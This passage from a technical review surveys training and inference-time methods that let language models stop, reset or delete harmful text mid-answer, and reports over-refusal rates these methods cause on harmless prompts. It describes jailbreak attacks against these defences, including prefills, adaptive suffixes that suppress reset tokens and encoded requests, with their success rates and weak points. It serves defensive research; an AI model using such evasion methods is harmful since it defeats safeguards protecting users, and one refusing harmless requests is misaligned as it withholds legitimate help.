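These results are a reason to score the whole answer when evaluating safety steering, since a change that works at the start may not last. They don't show that models resist being steered towards refusal, because McKenzie and colleagues steered towards irrelevant topics and left safety-related steering for future work. A refusal is also a coherent reply to a request, so it may be less likely than a sudden change of subject to make the model restart.

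Training produced only part of this behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers that start off-topic, acknowledge the mistake and then correct it. The model then restarted more often, but about the same share of restarts improved the answer.

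## Models trained to notice and undo a harmful start

Most safety training aims at prevention, making a harmful answer less likely to begin. Prevention has to work for every wording, language and encoding of a request, but developers can train on only a small sample of them. Recovery training teaches the model to stop, correct or delete harmful answers that begin anyway.

A harmful answer may also be easier to recognise once the model has written part of it. In tests of Any-Depth Alignment, Zhang and colleagues found that the model's hidden states at inserted assistant headers separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers grew longer. The methods in this section train a model to act on such signs, while others add a check during writing without any training.

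Qi and colleagues use a short calculation to show how prevention can stay shallow. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second is still 1. Such a model never starts the harmful answer itself, but it completes any that an attacker has started.

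### Training on answers that turn into refusals

To lower the second factor, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model saw the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learnt to continue with the refusal. The loss was

$$-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the training doesn't make the model more likely to produce them. The examples break off mid-sentence and don't read as coherent prose. Qi and colleagues also mixed in harmless instructions with the original model's own answers, to preserve the model's other behaviour.

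| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The large improvement on prefills is the least surprising result, because prefills resemble the training examples. Suffix attacks still succeeded almost one time in five. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection.

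Bach and colleagues tested the same training on the same model and measured a drop in attack success rate (ASR) from 23.0% to 0.8% for prefills and from 51.0% to 1.6% for suffixes. Results on Llama 2 may not carry over to other models, though. The group's own training method left a prefill ASR of 0.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Course-correction

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, first measured how often existing models recover from a harmful start without special training. They took 500 harmful requests with harmful answers and prefilled the model's response with the first 10 to 80 tokens of each answer. For each prefill they sampled 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens, and a language model judged whether each one changed course.

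The average recovery rate ranged from 10.3% for Qwen2-0.5B to 96.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Model size did not reliably predict recovery, since Qwen2-7B recovered 85.5% of the time and Qwen2-72B only 18.2%. Several models recovered less often after longer prefills, but for Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna the rate fell at first and then rose. Xu and colleagues suggest that a longer text gives these models more evidence of harm, or that they tend to add a warning after presenting the harmful content. The 32-token limit excludes most of these late corrections, which are of little use, but the test therefore cannot show whether an early correction lasts.

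To teach earlier correction, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from $p_{\text{ref}}$. If both answers begin with the same words, the probability of those words appears in both terms and cancels. Pairing a harmful answer with a copy that breaks off and corrects itself therefore trains the model only on what to do at the break, without rewarding the harmful opening.

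Xu and colleagues built six answers for each of 50,000 requests. One was safe throughout, one was harmful throughout, and four started harmful but switched to a correction about 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through. To produce the corrections, they added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" and let Llama-2-Chat continue. They ranked the safe answer first, then the corrected answers from earliest correction to latest, and the fully harmful answer last. Each request's six answers form 15 pairs, for a total of 750,000. Three annotators checked 200 of the corrections and accepted 98%.

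After training, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B corrected themselves more often, and all four kinds of jailbreak tested succeeded less often. General benchmark scores fell by less than 1%.

### How backtracking works

Backtracking removes the harmful opening, which the two previous methods leave in the answer before the refusal. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2025), the model can write a special reset token at any point and then start a new answer. The software returns only the text after the token. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which can help it write a safer one.

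The reset token is an ordinary entry in the vocabulary, so the model assigns it a probability at every step. The model therefore acts as its own classifier, and no second model is needed.

The training data consists of requests with one safe answer $y^+$ and one unsafe answer $y^-$. For each unsafe answer, Zhang and colleagues tried openings of random length until the guard model Llama Guard 2 classified one as unsafe. This opening, $u$, is long enough to contain a sign of harm but usually shorter than the whole answer. The first stage of training minimises

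$$-\log p(R, y^+ \mid x, u) \;-\; \log p(y^+ \mid x),$$

where $R$ is the reset token. The first term teaches the model to reset after $u$ and then answer safely. The second is ordinary training on safe answers. As in Qi and colleagues' method, the harmful text $u$ appears only as context, so the loss never rewards the model for writing it.

The second stage uses DPO with two kinds of pair.

| Lesson | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
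|---|---|---|
| Reset after harm | Unsafe opening, reset, safe answer | Whole unsafe answer |
| Otherwise continue | Whole safe answer | Safe opening, reset, unsafe answer |

The shared opening cancels in both rows, so again the model learns only what to do next. But the rejected answer in the second row contains a needless reset and also ends in harm, so the model may learn to avoid only the harm. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair that would penalise resetting from one safe answer to another, but they did not try it.

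### The backtracking experiment

Zhang and colleagues started from the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B because the chat versions already had safety training that could obscure the effect. They used 12,260 pairs of ordinary answers and 1,367 safety pairs. For each model, they also trained a control on the same data without resets. They tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts from four public sets and used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers.

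| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Answers with a reset | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Control, first stage | 10.6% | – | 5.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Backtracking, first stage | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Control, both stages | 10.8% | – | 5.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Backtracking, both stages | 6.1% | 60.6% | 4.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | Control, first stage | 5.3% | – | 6.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | Backtracking, first stage | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.82 |
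| Llama-3-8B | Control, both stages | 5.2% | – | 6.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | Backtracking, both stages | 1.5% | 49.9% | 7.12 |

The first stage made little difference because the models hardly ever reset after it. Most of the gain came with the preference pairs.

Zhang and colleagues report in the published abstract, as in the first version, that backtracking reduced Llama's harmful answers from 6.1% to 1.5%, but the starting rate should be 5.2%. The published table gives 6.1% only for Gemma after backtracking, so the abstract may have mixed up the two models. The fully trained Llama control's rates on the four prompt sets, weighted by size, also average 5.2%. Measured against that control, backtracking reduced harmful answers from about 54 to 15, a factor of 3.5 rather than four.

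The same guard model chose the reset points in training and judged the final answers, so any kind of harm it fails to detect was probably missed in both training and testing. A replication should use a different model to judge the answers.

These results are for greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, the Llama control gave harmful answers to 14.4% of prompts and the backtracking model to 2.8%. With ten samples per prompt, the control gave at least one harmful answer to 66% of prompts and the backtracking model to 16%. For Gemma, the figures were over 80% and 39%.

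Resets also take time. On the safety prompts, users of the Llama model waited one second longer on average for the first token of the final answer, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset. Operators can make resets rarer by subtracting a constant from the reset token's score. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay and left safety about the same, while subtracting 20 doubled the share of harmful answers.

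Zhang and colleagues then attacked the fully trained models. One attack was adaptive, meaning it searched for a suffix that would both draw a harmful answer and suppress the reset token. The table gives the ASR and, in brackets, the share of answers containing a reset.

| Attack | Gemma control | Gemma backtracking | Llama control | Llama backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 50.4% | 11.6% (92.7%) | 85.0% | 2.6% (98.9%) |
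| Genetic algorithm | 82.0% | 60.0% (23.5%) | 84.0% | 37.0% (84.5%) |
| Suffix | 77.0% | 32.0% (53.0%) | 62.5% | 16.5% (69.0%) |
| Adaptive suffix | 82.0% | 27.5% (34.5%) | 73.0% | 21.0% (36.5%) |

Backtracking helped against every attack, including the adaptive one, but only the prefill results on Llama come close to what a deployed system would need. The genetic algorithm was the most effective attack, perhaps because its long, role-play-like prompts were unlike anything in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the models is adequately robust.

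### BSAFE and partial rewriting

A reset discards the whole answer, which suits a request the model should refuse but is wasteful when several pages of useful code contain one offensive comment. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to replace only the harmful part. The model writes a backtrack token, repeats the harmful passage exactly, writes a replace token and a safer version, and then continues. Each safety policy can have its own backtrack token, so an operator can, for example, make corrections for medical advice rarer than those for racism.

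Gemma 2 27B wrote the replacements and 128,000 training examples in which an answer to a harmless question turns offensive or dangerous at some point. The test set contained 100 similar prefilled answers that began helpfully and broke off inside a harmful passage. On Gemma 2 9B, the ASR was 52% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model, 45% with resetting and 9% with BSAFE. Scores on two maths benchmarks hardly changed. In a separate test, Sel and colleagues fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples. Prefills then succeeded 12% of the time if the training loss protected the backtrack tokens, and 28% if it protected only the first few tokens of an answer.

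Three features of this test favour BSAFE. The test prefills closely resemble the training examples, and the comparison with resetting covers no other kind of attack. The judge, Gemini 2.0, also scored the prefill as part of the answer, with instructions to count any harmful information even if a refusal followed. An ordinary model that refused at once could therefore fail because of the attacker's text, which BSAFE can delete. The resetting baseline is also unclear, because Sel and colleagues at one point attribute it to Qi and colleagues, whose method has no reset token and deletes nothing. With only 100 examples, an attack success rate of 9% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 16%.

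### Removing a stated number of tokens

Repeating the harmful passage takes time. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF; Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025) replaced the repetition with a command to delete the last X tokens. The model writes one token for the type of violation and one for the command, then continues. The software removes the X tokens from the text the user receives, but they stay in the model's context.

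Suppose a 12-token insult appears after 100 good tokens and the model notices it immediately. A reset wastes 113 tokens, counting the reset token. BSAFE wastes 26, because it writes the insult twice and adds two markers. RLBF wastes 14. In Sel and colleagues' measurements, RLBF used roughly 70 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE.

They also changed the training data, because BSAFE's examples had made ordinary answers worse. In a head-to-head comparison, a model trained on those examples won only 28.2% of the time against a standard model. Each example in the new data, BSAFE+, is a good answer from the model itself with a harmful passage inserted at a plausible place. The original text then provides the continuation after the passage is deleted. This raised the win rate to 49.4%.

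As printed, the training input contains the good text before the insertion but not the harmful passage, which would teach the model to delete good text. The passage presumably belongs in the input, with no loss computed on its tokens, but anyone rebuilding this stage should check the code.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and a critic, another language model, looks for violations and marks where they are. The answer then earns a reward:

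| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer and deletes nothing | +1 |
| Writes something harmful and leaves it | −1 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |

Reinforcement learning makes answers with high rewards more likely. Let $q$ be the chance that a passage is harmful, and suppose that the model always continues well after a deletion. The average reward is $q - 0.5(1-q)$ for deleting the passage and $(1-q) - q$ for leaving it, so deletion is better rewarded when $q$ is above about 0.43. An answer that was never harmful gets the same reward as one that the model repaired.

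Sel and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of several sizes. Their baselines were the instruction-tuned models, models trained with the same rewards except those for backtracking, and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model so that its internal states are disrupted when it is about to produce harmful text. They also tested BSAFE+, the model after the first stage alone. In the table, the first two ASR columns give the range across models. The mid-answer attack inserts harmful text into an answer that began harmlessly.

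| Method | Harmful requests | Mid-answer attack | Suffix attack, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 24–28% | 68–81% | 65.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% | 62.6% |
| Circuit Breakers | 17–21% | 13–18% | 10.7% |
| BSAFE+ | 14–17% | 3–6% | 6.6% |
| RLBF | 1–2% | 3–7% | 4.7% |

The second stage helped mainly with plain harmful requests. It made no difference to mid-answer attacks, whose success rate the first stage had already reduced to a few percent. When Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion commands, the ASR on harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the instruction-tuned model's 24%. This suggests that the improvement came mostly from deleting harmful text after starting to write it, though Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also taught the models to avoid harm in the first place.

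Even with a critic that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, the attack success rate on harmful requests was only 2% to 4%. An adaptive suffix attack modelled on the one by Zhang and colleagues did not change RLBF's attack success rate.

The suffix results are harder to interpret because Sel and colleagues don't name the model they tested. In that part of the paper, all four figures for the undefended model, including two for altered sampling settings, are identical to those Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The figures may come from the earlier paper rather than a new run. If so, the comparison may not be between versions of the same model.

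### Needless resets, missed harm and text already on screen

The backtracking Llama model reset in half of its answers to harmful prompts, although the control model gave harmful answers to only about one in twenty. Many of the resets must therefore have discarded harmless text, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such false positives. In one of their examples, the model refuses, resets and then refuses again. Even their example of a correct reset discards only a remark that the model may not be the best one to write the requested tutorial. A needless reset mostly just delays the answer, but a needless deletion in BSAFE or RLBF could be worse, because it might remove a useful sentence from the middle of an answer. The published tests of general ability for both methods consist mainly of knowledge, reasoning and maths questions, which are unlikely to reveal such deletions.

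These models can also fail to detect harm. In another example, a user who claims to be a film director asks for a message threatening an actor, and the backtracking model writes it without resetting. On three of the smaller models trained with RLBF, 2% to 4% of mid-answer attacks involving hate speech succeeded, compared with 6% to 8% of those involving illegal drugs.

A reset doesn't guarantee a safe second attempt. Against the genetic algorithm, the Llama model reset in 84.5% of answers, yet 37.0% of the attacks succeeded. If both rates describe the same answers, at least 21.5% of answers were harmful after a reset, even if all of the 15.5% without a reset were harmful too. Zhang and colleagues note that a simple remedy is to return a fixed refusal whenever the model resets.

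All the deletion methods also rely on the operator controlling the special tokens. Someone who runs an open-weight model can block these tokens or read the raw output, including the discarded text.

For ordinary users, the main problem is streaming, because the provider cannot tell when the first words of an answer appear whether a reset will follow 200 tokens later. The provider can hold back the whole answer until the model has finished, or show the text immediately and withdraw it after a reset, by which time the user may have read or copied it. The extra second that Zhang and colleagues measured applies only to the second option, because it is a delay in producing the first token that is not later discarded.

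RLBF addresses this with a small buffer that holds back the most recent tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a 20-token buffer delays output by less than half a second, but it cannot hide all of a 60-token passage if the model detects the harm only at the end. Tests of these methods should therefore report how much harmful text appeared on screen before the model deleted it.

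## Self-checks added while the model writes

A model can also check its own unfinished answer without retraining. The software pauses the answer, has the model judge the text so far, and then lets the model continue, goes back or stops. Self-Examination originally checked only once, after the answer was complete. Most of the methods below check earlier and more often, which takes more computation.

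### RAIN

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, combined self-checks with a search through possible continuations. Their method, short for Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, builds an answer one short passage at a time:

1. Sample several candidates for the next passage.
2. Pick a candidate, follow it to the end of the text explored so far, and ask the model whether the response is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1.
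3. Update the average scores of the passages along that path and of passages with a similar meaning. Sample new continuations, then rewind to where the search began.
4. Repeat until the most-visited candidate has a high enough average score or the search reaches its limit. Add that candidate to the answer and start again.

At each step, the search follows the candidate with the highest value of

$$v + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

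where $v$ is the candidate's average score, $p$ is the probability the model gives it, $n$ is the number of visits to it, and $N$ is the number of visits to all the candidates together. The constant $c$, which Li and colleagues set to 2, controls how much the search explores. Suppose candidate A has a probability of 0.6, but its only visit ended in a "harmful" verdict. Candidate B has a probability of 0.2 and no visits yet. A gets −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 and B gets 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so the search tries B next.

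RAIN gives the model each question twice and swaps the option labels A and B the second time. A model that always answers A then scores +1 once and −1 once, so its bias toward a letter doesn't affect the search.

On a set of sensitive questions, RAIN raised the share of harmless answers from 82.2% to 97.0% for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, as judged by GPT-4. Sampling 500 complete answers and having the model choose the best one reached 88.1% and took 500 times as much computation as a single answer. RAIN took 3.8 to 4.4 times as long as ordinary generation on three large models.

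Smaller models gained much less, probably because their verdicts were unreliable. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA recognised harm correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and its share of harmless answers rose only from 64.4% to 69.3%. Accuracy was 81% for the 30-billion model and 98% for the 70-billion LLaMA 2. RAIN also reduced the ASR of suffix attacks on Vicuna more for larger models, from 86% to 72% at 7 billion parameters, from 83% to 38% at 13 billion and from 94% to 19% at 33 billion. Li and colleagues make no claim about attacks adapted to the method.

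Text that the search rejects never reaches the user, so a service could stream each passage once it is final. But RAIN cannot undo a final passage, and a harmful prefill would stay in the answer. The paper describes turning visit counts into probabilities to make the final choice, but its printed algorithm always takes the most-visited candidate, so anyone reproducing the method should check what the code does.

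### Progressive Self-Reflection

Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, replaced the search with a quick check at fixed points. In Progressive Self-Reflection (PSR), the model writes 32 tokens, and the software then adds the words "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful", followed by the text so far and the start of a verdict. The model doesn't have to write a reply. The software compares the probabilities of two possible next words and raises an alarm if

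$$p(\text{“harmful”} \mid \text{check}) > p(\text{“harmless”} \mid \text{check}).$$

If there is no alarm, the software removes the added words and the model continues. Otherwise, the software discards everything after the last checkpoint that passed, and the model tries again from there. The rule has no margin, so probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30 have the same effect as 0.90 and 0.01.

It is unclear how the return works. Phan and colleagues describe it as resampling from the last safe point, but they tested it with greedy decoding, which would produce the same harmful text again. They also mention a safe fallback as an alternative. Anyone replicating the method should check what the code does, because outputting a fixed refusal is a different method from letting the model generate another response.

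The table shows ASRs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without checks, with up to eight checks, and with checks until the end of the answer.

| Test | Qwen, none | Qwen, 8 | Qwen, to the end | Llama, none | Llama, 8 | Llama, to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prefixes (HEx-PHI) | 44.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 77.5% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| Suffix attack | 43.5% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 73.9% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
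| Rewriting attack | 36.7% | 22.5% | 20.4% | 28.6% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Encoded requests | 93.3% | 35.6% | 30.2% | 96.4% | 70.7% | 60.5% |
| Language games | 95.8% | 91.6% | 84.8% | 88.6% | 60.3% | 46.2% |

The paper's headline figures, drops from 44.4% to 3.8% for Qwen and from 77.5% to 5.9% for Llama, come from the first row. They measure recovery from a harmful opening, not resistance to jailbreaks in general, and the Qwen and Llama figures use different numbers of checks. If the software finds no safe checkpoint and returns to the beginning, it may also delete the attacker's opening, which would make this test easier than the others.

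PSR misses harm that the model itself doesn't detect, as the results for encoded requests and language games show. With eight checks, three ASRs on Llama are still above 30% in Phan and colleagues' table, including the 70.7% for encoded requests, although they write that all of them fell below 30%. PSR can also miss harm that appears late in an answer, because eight checks cover only the first 256 tokens and answers in the attack tests could be twice that long.

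Checking the prompt can stop some of the attacks that self-checks miss. On Qwen2.5-14B, encoded requests still succeeded 31.5% of the time when PSR ran to the end. Two classifiers that read only the request blocked all the encoded requests but did almost nothing against harmful prefixes. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless requests those classifiers would block.

More checks take more time, so Phan and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict how many each request needs. It reads the model's hidden state and estimates how many rounds would pass before a check found harm, with zero for harmless requests. They measured speed on ordinary summarisation and safety on harmful prefills of 10 tokens:

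- On Llama, the predictor gave an ASR of 8% and took about 4,000 seconds. One fixed check gave 10% and took 4,822 seconds.
- On Qwen, the predictor gave an ASR below 3% and took 2,752 seconds. Two fixed checks took nearly 4,220 seconds for the same level of safety.

The saving comes mostly from skipping checks on harmless requests. But the predictor decides near the start, when a disguised request may still look harmless, so it may skip the later checks meant to catch such requests. A tester should therefore run the full set of jailbreaks with the predictor switched on.

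PSR hardly changed scores for summarisation, maths and general knowledge, though such tasks are a poor guide to needless refusals.

### Reminders inside the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so a defence can also intervene in that working. SafePath does this by starting the reasoning with an eight-token primer, "Let's think about safety first". *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the main one, fine-tuning teaches the model to write the primer itself when a request is harmful. In the zero-shot version, the software inserts the primer for every request and leaves the weights unchanged. Only the zero-shot version is an inference-time method, so researchers who use SafePath as a baseline need to state which version they ran.

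The next table compares the zero-shot version with two simpler ways of changing the reasoning, on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The harm score is the average of two benchmarks, and lower is better. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on two maths tests and one science test.

| Method | Harm, 7B | Reasoning, 7B | Harm, 32B | Reasoning, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 65.3 | 25.9 | 74.9 |
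| Skip the reasoning | 4.3 | 47.3 | 3.0 | 55.2 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 15.2 | 40.8 | 4.5 | 49.9 |
| Primer | 18.5 | 64.7 | 11.8 | 74.1 |

The primer removed more than half of the measured harm and barely changed the average reasoning score. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell by only half a point, but accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark dropped from 90.4% to 80.6%. A higher science score partly offset that drop in the average.

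Training made the primer more effective. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the harm score on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, fell from 36.2 to 20.7 with the inserted (zero-shot) primer and to 7.7 with the trained one. The trained version also cut the success rate of rewriting attacks from 95.0% to 26.3%. Jeung and colleagues found that the trained model repeated the primer later in its reasoning, more than eight times per answer under rewriting attacks but only 0.22 times per maths problem. In the zero-shot version, the software inserts the primer once and does not check what follows.

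The primer adds only eight tokens, but its wording and position affect the results. Models trained to begin with "I think it's a harmful request" gave fewer harmful answers, but their MATH-500 accuracy fell to 47.6%. When Jeung and colleagues moved a zero-shot reminder to the end of the reasoning, harm scores were higher than with the primer at the start, by 30.4 points on the 7-billion-parameter model and 18.1 points on the 8-billion-parameter model.

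SafeRemind is designed to add a self-check at a better moment. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, first examined the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on harmful requests. Paragraphs questioning whether the request was safe made up about 15% of the reasoning behind safe answers and 4% of the reasoning behind unsafe ones. They tended to appear where the model's next-token prediction was relatively certain.

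SafeRemind measures certainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, without the rescaling that TERM uses. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, and two at 0.5 give 0.69. SafeRemind calculates the entropy at every line break in the reasoning and inserts a reminder if it is below 0.5, at most once per answer. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a line of reasoning. Low entropy does not indicate harm, and it can trigger the reminder just as easily while the model is solving a maths problem.

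The reminder includes a question about whether the request could be harmful, a list of 14 categories of harm, and a warning that adding a disclaimer may not be enough. Kim and colleagues compared this timing with inserting the reminder at fixed positions, using the same 7-billion-parameter model. They used Llama Guard 3 to assess the safety of responses to harmful JailbreakBench requests, and a keyword list to count refusals of harmless XSTest prompts.

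| Reminder | Safe answers | Harmless prompts refused | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always, in the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always, in the reasoning | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always, in the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| At low entropy | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

Waiting for low entropy before adding the reminder preserved most of the model's maths ability, but it was less safe than always adding the reminder to the reasoning. Needless refusals still rose more than fourfold. Allowing up to four reminders raised safe answers to 97.0% and needless refusals to 24.4%. A control that inserted the reminder at a random line break would show how much the entropy signal contributes.

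Both measures have weaknesses. The 14 categories in the reminder closely match the 14 that Llama Guard 3 looks for, so the model is prompted with much the same criteria used to judge it. The keyword list includes single words such as "illegal", which can appear in a helpful answer, so some of the 19.2% may not be real refusals. Using a different judge would address the first problem, and reading the answers flagged by the keyword list would address the second.

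The attack tests are also less demanding than they seem. With SafeRemind, 88% to 97% of answers were judged safe under four kinds of jailbreak. But under three of the four, 57% to 68% of the undefended model's answers were already judged safe, compared with 53% for plain harmful requests, perhaps because the attacks drew confused or irrelevant text.

SafeRemind needs access to the token probabilities and control over the reasoning. Measuring entropy adds almost no computation, but the reminder is several sentences long and may prompt further reasoning, so a speed test should count all the extra tokens. SafeRemind doesn't check the final answer, and a model that never reaches low entropy at a line break gets no reminder. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) retested PSR, SafeRemind and zero-shot SafePath on newer reasoning models and found that the methods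 either had limited effect or lowered the ASR but caused more needless refusals.

### Two forms of Any-Depth Alignment

Safety-trained models tend to refuse right after the assistant header, so Any-Depth Alignment (ADA) reinserts this header partway through an answer. ADA runs this check on a temporary copy of the conversation and reuses the computations stored for the earlier text.

In the look-ahead form, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header. If they contain a refusal, the system shows it to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise, the system discards them and the model continues its original answer. This form needs no training or access to hidden states. Zhang and colleagues approximated it on Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's online service, where it raised the refusal rate after long harmful prefills from at most about 15% to at least 90%.

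The probe form doesn't generate any text. It reads the hidden state $h$ of one header token at one layer and calculates

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Zhang and colleagues trained this small classifier on 600,000 hidden states, taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless answers.

The jailbreak tests ran a check every 25 tokens, and the example interval suggested for the look-ahead is 100 tokens. The interval largely determines the overhead. A 20-token look-ahead can increase the number of generated tokens by up to 80% if it runs every 25 tokens, and by up to 20% if it runs every 100. The probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the answer is. For a 500-token answer that takes ten seconds to write, 20 probe checks would add about half a second. A separate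 guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token answer once.

### ADA's comparison after 500 harmful tokens

Zhang and colleagues prefilled Gemma-2-9B's answers with 500 harmful tokens and compared ADA with several alternatives. The table shows how often each method refused or blocked harmful requests from four sets, then how often it refused or flagged harmless XSTest prompts.

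| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Trained for deeper refusals | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-Examination | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 8.6% |
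| ADA, look-ahead | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| ADA, probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

Self-Examination, the 2023 self-check, did far better than the model trained for deeper refusals with Qi and colleagues' method. That training had covered harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, so openings of 500 tokens were much longer than any the model had trained on. Self-Examination also beat ADA's look-ahead on all four sets.

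Self-Examination's weakness is false alarms. It flagged 20.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the undefended model refused 14.0%, but these figures measure different things. The undefended model's figure counts its own refusals, whereas the figures for Self-Examination, the guard models and ADA count prompts that a check flagged and may leave out refusals written by the model. A user of the probe could therefore see around 14% of harmless prompts refused, not 0.4%. With Self-Examination, the total could be anywhere from 20.6% to 34.6%, depending on how many prompts were both flagged by the check and refused by the model. The trained model's 12.8% is also ambiguous, because the paper describes it as the increase over the undefended model, but it looks like a total.

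The probe may have achieved near-perfect detection partly by learning to recognise a GPT model's writing style. Zhang and colleagues obtained the harmful prefills from a GPT model that they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. According to their appendix, the probe's harmful training examples also came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless examples came from public conversation datasets.

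Jailbreaks in the prompt test this better, because the protected model then writes the harmful text itself. The next table gives the average ASR over four attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. Each defense runs a check every 25 tokens.

| Model | Undefended | Self-Examination | ADA, look-ahead | ADA, probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
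| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The probe still worked well on text from five different models, so writing style cannot explain all of its success. Granite Guardian was slightly better on four of the five, though a 1.5-point gap is only three attempts out of 200. Self-Examination and the look-ahead both rely on the model to call its own text harmful or refuse to continue, and both were unreliable on Qwen and Ministral. Self-Examination also failed on reasoning models, which need to write at length before they reach a good verdict.

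An attack counted as a success only if no check raised an alarm, so these rates don't count harmful text that the user received before an alarm. With a check every 25 tokens, up to 25 harmful tokens can appear before the next check, and more if an early check misses them.

Operators who fine-tune their model should test the probe again afterwards. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B for 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, and the probe still caught over 99% of 100-token prefills, but it became worse at stopping jailbreaks. One attack that evolves its prompts succeeded 2% of the time before fine-tuning, 34% after 100 steps and 50% after 500. Running the check without the fine-tuned weights reduced the success rate to 16% at 100 steps and 38% at 500.

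## Measuring harm, needless refusals and delay

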